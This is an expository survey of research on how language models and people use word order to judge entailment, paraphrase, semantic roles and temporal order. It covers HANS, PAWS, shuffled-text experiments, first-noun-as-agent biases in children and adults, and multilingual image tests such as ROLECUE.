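BERT's 16% on the lexical overlap pairs is an average over five templates, and the differences between them matter for the question of order.

| Template | Example of a pair that is not an entailment | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% |
| Passive | "The senators were recommended by the managers" / "The senators recommended the managers" | 0% |
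| Relative clause | "The actors advised the manager who the tourists saw" / "The manager advised the tourists" | 18% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents advised the tourists" | 39% |

BERT did better than the other models on these pairs, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that it may make more use of word order. But all of BERT's success came from sentences with a third participant, and it failed completely on the simplest cases, where two people exchange roles.

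The swap and passive templates also show how BERT was misreading the sentences. Given the hypothesis "The lawyer saved the author", a model that relies on lexical overlap accepts any swap or passive premise containing all of those words, while a model that assumes the first noun in a sentence is the agent accepts only the premises that start with the lawyer.

| Premise | Does it entail "The lawyer saved the author"? | Lexical overlap | First noun is the agent | BERT on HANS pairs of this form |
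|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Yes | Right | Wrong | 100% |
| The lawyer was saved by the author. | No | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |
| The author saved the lawyer. | No | Wrong | Right | 0% |

BERT's results match lexical overlap in every row and the first-noun rule in only one. Its errors in 2019 therefore came from giving word order too little weight, the opposite of an order-of-mention shortcut. It failed exactly where the nouns' roles depend on word order and verb form.

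DA has no information about word order, so it could not use it to judge entailment. BERT does have this information, and McCoy and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the same version of BERT can make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling the subject from the object. They doubt that fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset erased this ability. More likely, MultiNLI provided little training signal for using subjects and objects when judging entailment. In support of this, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100% after they added pairs built from the same templates to its training data.

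SPINN received the grammatical structure of each sentence as part of its input, but it still got only 3% of the swapped pairs right and none of the non-entailed passives. This suggests that a model can be given a sentence's structure and still answer from the words alone.

### Flights to and from Florida

A model can also mistake shared words for shared meaning when judging paraphrase, which requires entailment in both directions rather than only from premise to hypothesis. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite trips. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but only sometimes mean the same thing.

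The usual training data had few such pairs. Quora Question Pairs, a collection of about 400,000 pairs from a question-and-answer website, had roughly 1,000 in which both questions used exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. As with MultiNLI, a model that treated shared words as shared meaning would usually be right.

To produce counterexamples, Zhang and colleagues had a program exchange words within real sentences. It works in three steps:

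1. Software labels every word with its part of speech and every name as a person, place or organisation, which turns the sentence into a template with, for example, two slots for places.
2. The program refills the slots with the sentence's own words, putting each only where a word of its kind belongs. New York and Florida can trade places with each other but not with "flights".
3. A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best one only if it reads about as naturally as the original.

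Swapping two words turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps change the meaning. People judged that 88% of the pairs made from Wikipedia sentences and 67% of those made from Quora questions were not paraphrases.

A dataset containing only swaps would have replaced one shortcut with another, the assumption that the same words in a new order mean something different. But "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia" mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues obtained pairs like these by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which tends to reorder phrases while preserving their meaning. Five people then judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four of them agreed. Paraphrases make up 44.2% of the pairs in the finished Wikipedia part and 31.3% in the Quora part,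 for which machine translation worked poorly.

After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT scored 90.5% on such pairs but only 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. Labeling every PAWS pair a paraphrase would score about 31%, so BERT was labeling nearly every pair a paraphrase. When Zhang and colleagues added some 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its score on ordinary pairs stayed the same. The improvement is real but smaller than the rise from 33.5% suggests, because a model that rejected every PAWS pair would score about 69%.

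The weaker models' results show that the extra training taught word order. A model that represents a sentence only by its words and pairs of adjacent words rose from 29.0% to 30.0% with that training. On the Wikipedia part, where all the models trained on PAWS pairs from the start, it scored 55.8% and DA 57.1%, about what a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". BERT scored 90.4%. When Zhang and colleagues gave DA a component that reads each sentence in sequence, its score rose to 68.6%.

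### Scrambled sentences

HANS and PAWS use sentences chosen because word order matters in them. From 2020, several groups instead shuffled the words of ordinary test items and checked whether the models' answers changed.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. For six tasks with two possible answers, they took items that a model had answered correctly, half for each answer, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each item. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct, averaged over the three models, after this shuffle and after a milder change that only swapped two random nouns.

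| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does the premise entail the hypothesis? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are the two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are the two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the film review favourable? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

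The baseline for these figures is 50%, because a model that recognised every shuffled question as nonsense would always answer "not a duplicate" and be right about the half of the items that were never duplicates. If the models tested gave that answer for all of that half, the 83.2% on the duplicate-question task means that they still accepted about two thirds of the real duplicates after shuffling.

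Swapping nouns is the more informative experiment, because the result is still grammatical. A question about how smoking marijuana can give you lung cancer became one about how "smoking cancer" can give you "lung marijuana". On the duplicate-question task, 86.9% of the models' answers stayed the same after such swaps.

Models that ignored word order may not have been wrong to do so in every task. A film review containing "thrilling" is probably favourable in any order, and the meaning of a shuffled question is often still clear. Mahowald and colleagues found that people can guess who did what from shuffled words almost nine times in ten. Pham and colleagues conclude mainly that GLUE rarely requires word order, and their data supports this well. Shuffling did reduce performance to chance on CoLA, the one task that tests grammar directly.

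Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled both sentences of NLI pairs so that no word kept its place. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily", and RoBERTa still labelled it as entailing an equally scrambled hypothesis about boats near bars. For 98.7% of MultiNLI examples, at least one scrambled version got the correct label, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the originals.

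The researchers made 100 scrambled versions of each example, and the 98.7% is the share of examples for which a model succeeded on at least one of them. It doesn't mean that scrambling leaves 98.7% of answers unchanged. A program that picked one of the three labels at random each time would score about 100% on this measure, because its chance of failing all 100 attempts is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Sinha and colleagues report that the models' label probabilities were far from an even split, so the models weren't guessing.

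In a second study, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, largely the same group (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) moved the scrambling to pre-training. They pre-trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on tasks in normal English. Averaged over the tasks scored by accuracy, it was only 3.3 percentage points behind a model pre-trained on the original text. Even on PAWS it reached 89.7%, against 94.5%.

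One might infer that word order hardly matters to such models, but the same experiments point to a narrower conclusion. A version of RoBERTa without any information about the positions of words scored 57.2% on PAWS, so position was essential. The model with the scrambled upbringing had learned to use it during fine-tuning, from tens of thousands of PAWS pairs in normal order. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks, PAWS among them. (PAWS may also be somewhat easier than intended, since Sinha and colleagues mention later work that found a giveaway in the distance between swapped words.)

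They also tested grammar directly, without any fine-tuning. The models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in Wikipedia sentences where another noun stood between the subject and the verb. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the one trained on shuffled sentences 59.0%, with chance at 50%. Pre-training on shuffled text had made the model much worse at grammar, and most of the standard tasks hadn't shown this.

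Two replies followed in 2022. In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, Abdou and colleagues argued that models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order. This is partly because the earlier study shuffled whole words before the software split them into the smaller pieces that the model reads, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. Abdou and colleagues also identified tasks outside GLUE that need word order, often so much that fine-tuning couldn't make up for training on shuffled text.

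In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald examined how models internally represent sentences in which the words alone point to the wrong answer. The words are enough to identify the agent in "The chef chopped the onion", but only their order identifies it in "The onion chopped the chef". They found that BERT's early layers mostly reflect the role a noun usually has, while the later layers reflect the role that word order gives it.

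These findings are compatible with BERT's 0% on the swapped pairs of HANS. Papadimitriou and colleagues examined what BERT represents internally, while HANS tests the answers a fine-tuned BERT gives. The later layers can contain information about word order that has no influence on a classifier trained on data where shared words were nearly always enough to get the right answer.

### HANS after 2019

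Researchers still fine-tune BERT on MultiNLI, and the resulting models continue to fail HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT this way ten times and got an average accuracy of 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS. The models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Since half of the pairs are entailments, the two HANS figures imply that the models were right on about 97% of the entailed pairs and 7% of the others.

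Min and colleagues wanted to know whether stating explicitly who did what would help. They converted each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph with a node for the action and labelled links to its agent and patient. "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" have the same nodes, but the agent and patient links are swapped. A model that used these links should easily distinguish the two sentences.

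BERT did no better with the graphs. When it trained on them instead of the sentences, it answered "entailment" on 98.3% of HANS pairs, more than before. Min and colleagues suspect that it had learned to match nodes in place of words, which would be another form of lexical overlap. When it trained on sentences and graphs together, it answered "non-entailment" on about 87% of the pairs and scored 47%. All three versions have nearly the same overall accuracy on HANS, so that score doesn't show that the third makes the opposite mistake from the other two.

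Prompted models receive the question in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, without first being fine-tuned on MultiNLI. If the reliance on word overlap comes from MultiNLI, they have had less opportunity to learn it.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six such models, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three from the Mistral family, on HANS and four other NLI datasets. Without examples in the prompt, all six did poorly on HANS. One example improved their results markedly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so their poor results without examples may show only that they misinterpreted the task. Larger models did better than smaller ones. An 8-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained themselves on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) never rose above chance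 on HANS, though the released Llama model of that size, trained for much longer, did improve.

Madaan and colleagues also checked for contamination, meaning test sentences that appear in the training data. They found almost no HANS sentences in the data for the models they trained themselves. However, they don't report HANS scores by label, so the errors could lean towards "entailment", as BERT's do, or in neither direction.

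Min and colleagues provide more to go on for GPT-4o, which they asked to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the hypothesis follows.

| Model | How it came to the task | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentences | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 84% | 52% |
| BERT, sentences and graphs | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 83% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, sentences | Prompted, no examples | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, sentences | Prompted, five examples | 89% | 82% |
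| GPT-4o, sentences and graphs | Prompted, no examples | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, graphs only | Prompted, no examples | 68% | 70% |

GPT-4o scores 82% on HANS, well above the 50% it would get by relying on lexical overlap. The graphs seem to raise the score further, but Min and colleagues don't credit this to better understanding. Graphs of two similar sentences often look quite different, which led GPT-4o to answer "No" more often. That helps on HANS, where small differences tend to matter, but hurts on MultiNLI, where sentences with very different wording can have the same meaning.

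The same experiment gives a rough estimate of GPT-4o's overlap habit. Without graphs, it wrongly accepted between about 11% and 36% of the 15,000 non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with about 93% for the fine-tuned BERT. The upper bound assumes that all of its roughly 5,400 mistakes were false acceptances. The lower bound comes from what changed when the graphs were added. GPT-4o said "No" to 1,759 more pairs and got about 1,500 more right, so it must have correctly rejected about 1,600 more non-entailed pairs and wrongly rejected about 130 more entailed ones. It had therefore accepted at least about 1,600 non-entailed pairs without graphs.

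Prompting itself may explain little of this result. GPT-4o is far larger than BERT and learned from far more text, and Min and colleagues didn't fine-tune it on MultiNLI to see whether it would learn the shortcut there. HANS had also been public for about five years when OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the training data may have included it. Outsiders can't inspect that data as Madaan and colleagues could inspect their own. For the much stronger models released since, separate results for the swapped and passive pairs would be more informative than an overall HANS score, because lexical overlap and the first-noun rule predict different answers on those pairs.

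## The first-mentioned participant taken as the one who acts

BERT made errors on the passives in HANS because it gave word order too little weight. A reader can also rely on word order too much, ignoring the verb form and assuming that the first participant mentioned is the agent. Psychologists found this habit in people decades before anyone looked for it in language models.

### People misread passives too

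In 1970, the psychologist Thomas Bever proposed that listeners often treat a sequence of noun, verb and noun as agent, action and patient, without working out the rest of the grammar. *Good enough processing*, a review of research on such strategies, describes them as simple rules that fit most sentences and let people skip a full analysis.

Young children seem to rely heavily on this shortcut. According to *Do two and three year old children use an incremental first-NP-as-agent bias*, English-speaking children of two or three go through a stage in which they tend to act out passives as if they were actives. A child who hears "The cat was chased by the dog", for example, might make a toy cat chase a toy dog. These children may know the passive but take the first noun as the one acting as soon as they hear it, then find it hard to revise that interpretation, so their errors don't prove that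 they have yet to learn the construction.

In 2003, Fernanda Ferreira played adults unambiguous sentences and asked them to name the agent or the patient aloud. Burnsky and Staub describe her work in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences* with the example "The dog was bitten by the man". When asked "Who was the do-er?", participants sometimes answered "dog". Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) repeated and extended the experiment in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*. They summarise the original finding as showing that adults misread implausible passives significantly more often than plausible passives or actives, whether plausible or implausible.

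That comparison matters because two cues are at work. One is order, and the other is what people know about dogs.

| Sentence | Agent | First noun | Likelier biter | Misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | dog | dog (right) | dog (right) | Fewer |
| The man bit the dog. | man | man (right) | dog (wrong) | Fewer |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | dog | man (wrong) | dog (right) | Fewer |
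| The dog was bitten by the man. | man | dog (wrong) | dog (wrong) | Most |

Word order influences how adults interpret a sentence but doesn't determine it alone. They go wrong mostly when order and plausibility both suggest the wrong agent, as in "The dog was bitten by the man". They would misread "The man was bitten by the dog" just as often if they always took the first noun as the agent, and "The man bit the dog" just as often if they always chose the likelier biter.

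Even this weaker habit is in dispute. Bader and Meng argued in 2018 that people may understand a sentence correctly but then make errors when a question requires them to retrieve it from memory. Burnsky and Staub responded with two experiments that had people complete sentences instead, and concluded that real misinterpretation occurs. In any case, adults can be very good at passives. *Neural Connectivity in Syntactic Movement Processing* found no significant difference in accuracy between passives and actives, and nearly all of its participants got at least 90% right on every sentence type. They were slightly slower on passives, at 2,759 milliseconds against 2,642 for actives.

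### "Promised" and "told"

In "Cole told Joe to call", Joe is supposed to call, but in "Cole promised Joe to call", Cole is. The nouns come in the same order in both sentences, and neither states who calls, so a reader has to know how the two verbs work. Linguists call the "told" pattern object control, because the object of the main verb is the one who calls, and the "promised" pattern subject control.

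Carol Chomsky found in 1969 that children between five and ten often choose Joe as the caller in both "Cole told Joe to call" and "Cole promised Joe to call", although Cole is the caller in the second. She proposed that they pick the noun nearest to "to call". Michael Maratsos tested this in 1974 with passives such as "Joe was told by Cole to call", in which Cole is nearer but Joe is still the caller. Children correctly chose Joe, so they seemed to be choosing the patient of the main verb, the person who is told or promised something.

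In *The Curious Case of Control*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) gave such sentences to language models of the time, each followed by a question such as "Who called, Cole or Joe?" They used nine verbs like "told" and two like "promised" ("promise" and "threaten"), and ran every sentence with the names in both orders so that a preference for one name would cancel out. Different rules for choosing a name would produce different patterns of correct answers.

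| Rule for choosing the caller | Cole told Joe to call. (Joe) | Joe was told by Cole to call. (Joe) | Cole promised Joe to call. (Cole) | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First noun | Wrong | Right | Right | Three GPT-Neo models, Jurassic Jumbo |
| Noun nearest to "to call" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| Patient of the main verb | Right | Right | Wrong | T5, T0 and children |
| Agent of the main verb | Wrong | Wrong | Right | None |

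In both active sentences Cole is the first noun and also the agent, so the passive is needed to tell which of these leads a model to choose him. The largest group of models did better on the passive than on the active "told" sentences, which fits a preference for the first noun but not for the agent. GPT-3 and Jurassic Large fit none of the four rules. They did well on both active sentences and worse on the passive, as if they had learned to choose the second noun after verbs like "told" but not after "promised".

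The first-noun pattern is odd because the models' training text should have discouraged it. In a million sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found 10,435 that fit the "told" pattern and only 209 that fit the "promised" one. A model that had learned from these sentences who will call should have favoured the second noun, as the children in effect did. Perhaps the models carried over a pattern from simpler sentences, in which the first noun is usually the agent of the verb that follows. Predicting the next word seldom depends on knowing who will call, so the models may have learned little about it from the "told" sentences.

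In a second experiment, the prompt first gave the answers to two easier questions about the same sentence: who told someone to call, and whom they told. The first-noun models then improved on active "told" sentences and got worse on the other two kinds, as expected if the extra information weakened their tendency to choose the first noun. The extra information was not a general remedy, since GPT-3 rose from 78% to 99% on active "told" sentences but fell to zero on the passives, where it stopped producing readable answers.

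A third experiment tested whether the models could recognise when someone acts on purpose, as agents typically do. On a set balanced between "yes" and "no" answers, GPT-J, the largest of the GPT-Neo group, got 69% right without examples. T0 got only 60%, even though its answers about calling had fitted a rule based on roles. A model can therefore have some information about who acts deliberately and still answer control questions by position. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme claim only that the outputs match simple rules, not that the models apply them.

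### Roles inside the model

The answers to questions don't reveal whether a model has failed to register the roles or has registered them and not used them. Denning and colleagues therefore asked no questions. They looked at the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence, in four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. From each of their 94 base sentences they made four variants. Those for "The lawyer saved the author" were:

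| | Same roles | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The attorney rescued the writer. | The author saved the lawyer. |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer. | The attorney was rescued by the writer. |

Each layer of a model represents a sentence as a list of numbers, 768 in BERT and 4,096 in Llama 2. The researchers measured how closely the list for each variant resembled the list for the base sentence. In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which swaps who saved whom, than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they gave higher ratings to the pairs with the same meaning.

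This is not yet evidence of a first-noun rule. Turning an active sentence into a passive adds "was" and "by", and keeping track of both should help a model predict words. The numbers also reflect much else about a sentence, so a few of them could record the roles perfectly while hardly affecting the overall resemblance. If ten of BERT's 768 numbers tracked the agent, for example, reversing the roles would change those ten, while switching to the passive might change hundreds.

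In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for such a subset by training a simple classifier to judge from the numbers whether two sentences had the same roles. The classifier could have used a shortcut on the original sentences, since two of them mean the same if their nouns are in opposite orders and only one contains "by". So the researchers wrote 1,200 new sentences in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", for which no single shortcut of that kind works. They trained the classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair.

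Most scores were below 60%, with chance at 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, scored between 32% and 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out. That range looks more like a lucky fit to some constructions than a general record of roles.

They had more success with BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on each of the others. Using the best head, the classifier identified pairs with the same roles 79% of the time, and it did about equally well however much the constructions differed. In that head, the verb's representation drew more on the agent than on the patient in most constructions, wherever the two nouns stood. As a rough comparison, 70.3% of people rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than one with opposite roles.

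The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the computation. A head can find the agent and use that to determine which words to mix, but the model then combines the mixture with the output of the other heads and processes it further. The resulting representation of the whole sentence may contain only a little information about the roles. It is still unknown whether BERT's predictions depend on this head, and whether the other three models have one like it. Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT, because their method needs a model in which each word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

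Other work on models of that period also counts against a pure order rule. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models' scores for active and passive versions of the same sentence were highly correlated. A model that always took the first noun for the agent should rate "The chef chopped the onion" as likely and "The onion was chopped by the chef" as absurd. Models may still confuse the roles when both participants are alive and the event is unlikely, much as in Ferreira's experiments. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) found that models distinguish the recipient of a gift from the thing given in both active and passive sentences, even though "The woman was given the milk" starts with the recipient.

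### Red and blue in six languages

Abtahi and Maksud tested newer models in ROLECUE, with 192 generated images of a person in red and a person in blue taking part in one of 12 actions, such as pushing, feeding or washing. The person acting wears red in half the images and is on the left in half. Sentences in six languages describe the actions, each in an agent-first and a patient-first version.

The researchers asked the models three kinds of question. Two asked who was performing the action, one with only an image and the other with only a sentence. The third, the joint question, gave both and asked whether the sentence correctly described who was acting in the image. A wrong joint answer means little unless the model can do the other two tasks, and some models couldn't always tell from a still picture who was chasing whom. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, was right on 6.2% of the chasing images.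 The researchers therefore left chasing out for four of the eight main models.

The text-only questions test the order shortcut most directly because they need no picture. The table gives each model's accuracy on patient-first sentences, with 22 or 24 different sentences per language.

| Model | English | German | Turkish | Japanese | Korean | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 41.8% | 41.5% | 12.5% |
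| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.3% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.4% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

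Two of the larger models made no mistakes, so the sentences contain enough information to tell who acts. The other models' failures don't follow a single pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B was perfect on patient-first Turkish, Japanese and Korean but right on only four of 24 ordinary English passives. It did much better on the same passives when they came with a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B failed only in German.

A difference between German and the other five languages might explain this last result. In "Den Mann in Blau schiebt der Mann in Rot", "der" marks the man in red as the one pushing and "den" marks the man in blue as the one being pushed, but the sentence has the same noun-verb-noun order as an English active. Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Bangla normally put the verb at the end, and an English passive contains "by". This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit MiniCPM, which did even worse in Turkish.

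German speakers sometimes misread such sentences too, though apparently for another reason. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* found that people often interpreted implausible German sentences non-literally when the object came first, but hardly ever when the subject did. "Den Hund biss der Mann" means that the man bit the dog, but exchanging the two articles makes it mean that the dog bit the man, which is more plausible. Readers may assume that the speaker mixed up the articles. They would have no reason to assume this in ROLECUE, where red is as likely to push blue as blue is to push red.

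### What a score far below 50% means

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 18.8% and MiniCPM 6.8% on the joint questions with patient-first German sentences, while Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect. Half of the sentences match their images, so guessing, always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would each score about 50%.

A model that takes the first noun for the agent would score zero on sentences that name the agent second. Given "Blue is pushed by red", it would treat blue as the one pushing, so it would wrongly reject the sentence when the picture shows red pushing and wrongly accept it when the picture shows blue pushing. The same model would get every agent-first sentence right, as in the four-cell test.

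Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score of 18.8% is 66 right answers out of 352. Random guessing would get about 176 right, and very rarely fewer than 150. The 352 questions reuse a small number of sentences, so they aren't independent, but the score is still hard to explain without systematic reversal. The model's text-only score of 36.4% is weaker evidence, because it is only eight right out of 22 sentences, and random guessing would produce a score that low or lower about one time in seven.

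MiniCPM's scores need to be interpreted with caution. Its software returns only a letter, so an item counted as correct only if the model answered correctly with the options in both orders. Under that rule, guessing scores 25%, and always answering "A" scores zero. A score of 6.8% could therefore come from giving the same letter almost every time. The main evidence against this is that MiniCPM did well on many agent-first sentences under the same rule, which it could not have done by giving the same letter each time.

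### Saying yes to everything, and failing to combine

Several models had a different problem. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, accepted almost every sentence in several languages, whatever the picture showed, and so scored about 50% in those languages. These scores don't show whether the model relies on word order, and the researchers report them separately.

Models could also sometimes do both halves of the task but not the whole. To measure this, Abtahi and Maksud compared the person a model had named from the image with the person it had named from the sentence, making the comparison outside the model. InternVL3.5-8B was right on 99.4% of images and 100% of patient-first Japanese sentences, so this comparison was right 99.4% of the time. When asked the joint question directly, the model scored 54.5%.

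Much of that gap comes from the model's tendency to answer "yes". It accepted 99.4% of the matching sentences and 90.3% of the mismatched ones. When the researchers required stronger evidence for a "yes", using a threshold chosen on other actions, accuracy rose to 87.8%. The model must have been distinguishing matches from mismatches most of the time, but nearly all of its scores fell on the "yes" side of the original threshold. Choosing the new threshold required labelled examples that the model hadn't had in the original test, so the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable.

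These gaps have little to do with order of mention. Six of the ten largest gaps that Abtahi and Maksud list are for agent-first sentences, where the first-noun rule would give the right answer. MiniCPM's German and Turkish failures are different, because it misreads the sentences even without a picture.

### Warnings in the prompt

If a model merely overlooks an unusual word order, telling it to watch for one should help. Abtahi and Maksud tried two prompts on some of the cases where models had failed. One warned that the word order might be unusual and told the model to use the grammatical case marking. The other told it to identify the agent in the image, then the agent in the sentence, and then compare them. For Qwen3-VL-8B the results were:

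| Sentences | Plain question | Warning about word order | Identify both agents first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, agent-first | 62.5% | 55.2% | 54.2% |
| Turkish, patient-first | 62.5% | 65.1% | 50.5% |

The warning raised the Turkish score slightly and lowered the Japanese one. The step-by-step instruction pushed both scores towards chance and did no better with the other models. The prompts sometimes lowered MiniCPM's accuracy far below what it had reached on agent-first sentences with the plain question.

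Instructions may still help. Both prompts required a single letter as the answer, so a model told to identify two agents first couldn't write them down. The researchers also gave no worked examples. Models that write out their reasoning before answering might do better. The researchers tried two such models, but GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking didn't keep to the one-letter format, and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B was incompatible with their software.

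### How far the records support the test

Three recorded assessments agree on who is acting in each of the first 96 images. For the other 96, the two archived assessments are identical and have the same annotator ID, so one person may have made both. Two validators per language checked the sentences, but the records don't show how the researchers recruited them or whether they worked independently.

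Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B scored perfectly, so the test sentences are unlikely to be badly flawed. A model could hardly give the intended answer every time if the grammar supported a different one. Some sentences may still be awkward, which could hurt weaker models more. The instructions were in English for all six languages, so part of a model's trouble with Bangla, for example, might come from switching between languages.

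Abtahi and Maksud also ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a reference. They scored highly in general, with some variation between languages.

### Tests without pictures

No published text-only test appears to cover both passives and free word order in the strongest models of 2026. ROLECUE's text-only questions come closest, but they include only about two dozen patient-first sentences per language, which describe people in red and blue.

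*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests a different difficulty, using text-only questions about who did what in sentences with nested clauses. One sentence starts with a waiter and a mailman and has a teacher reading someone his rights, although it also mentions a police officer. Asked who read the mailman his rights, a model correctly named the teacher in its reasoning, but also wrote that the sentence didn't contain the answer. This confusion fits neither reliance on the first noun, which would have given the waiter, nor reliance on plausibility, which would have given the police officer.

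Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested people and models on passives of "blorked", a verb that no model could have seen before. Both had first learned, from active sentences, which nouns could blork and which could be blorked. Some of these sentences, such as "It is the ___ that the ___ has always blorked", put the object first, so word order alone couldn't show which noun did the blorking.

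In one version, white things blorked red things, a pattern that no known English verb follows. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, much as a garage houses a car. Every model did worse on passives than on actives. People were not reliably worse on passives in either version, though the researchers had excluded 38 of 118 participants, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern.

A third version, given only to the models, used sentences in which people blorked drinks. BERT did about as well on passives as on actives, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives, apparently because "blorked" had come to resemble "drank" or "sipped". GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Pythia still did worse on passives. The largest of these models has 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), far fewer than current leading systems. A drop in accuracy can also come from guessing rather than from taking the first noun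 for the agent. Still, the result suggests that some models handle passives by analogy with verbs they know. Tests built on familiar verbs such as "push" and "wash", including ROLECUE, would not detect that weakness.

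## Order of mention taken as order of time, cause or proof

Most readers of "The lawyer called. The author left." will assume that the call came first, although neither sentence gives a time. People usually describe events in the order they happened, so order of mention is a cue to time, much as it is a cue to who did what. It can also suggest which event caused the other, or which step of an argument comes first. A model can rely too much on order of mention for each of these inferences.

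### "Before" and "after"

When two sentences are connected only by their order, the order conveys part of the meaning. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) gives the example "Mary was very stressed about the job. Mary got the job." In the reverse order, the new job seems to be what stresses her.

Words such as "before" and "after" let a writer name the later event first. In all four sentences below, the lawyer calls and then the author leaves. The columns show how two faulty rules for finding the earlier event would perform on each sentence.

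| Sentence | The first-mentioned event is earlier | With "before", the first-mentioned event is earlier; with "after", the second |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer called before the author left. | Right | Right |
| After the lawyer called, the author left. | Right | Wrong |
| The author left after the lawyer called. | Wrong | Right |
| Before the author left, the lawyer called. | Wrong | Wrong |

A model would follow the second rule if it had learned what each word usually means in the middle of a sentence, but not that the order flips when the word comes at the start. A test that put the words only in the middle would miss this mistake. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a set of test sentences about invented things, includes both positions. One sentence is "Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened". Neither event exists, so a model can't answer from what it knows about festivals.

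Verbs of speaking and remembering can also put the later event first. In "The author remembers that the lawyer called", the call happened before the remembering. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) covers this case in its instructions for annotators, which also forbid using order of mention as evidence. Annotators who notice themselves relying on it must mark the pair as too hard to tell.

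Order of mention is a weaker cue to time than it seems. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* counted 3,333 pairs of events in a set of annotated articles and found that only 55.98% appeared in the order they happened. Always guessing that the first-mentioned event happened first would do little better than chance in those articles, so order was a weaker guide to time than it usually is to who did what. Fiction and recipes probably follow the order of events more closely than articles that open with the outcome.

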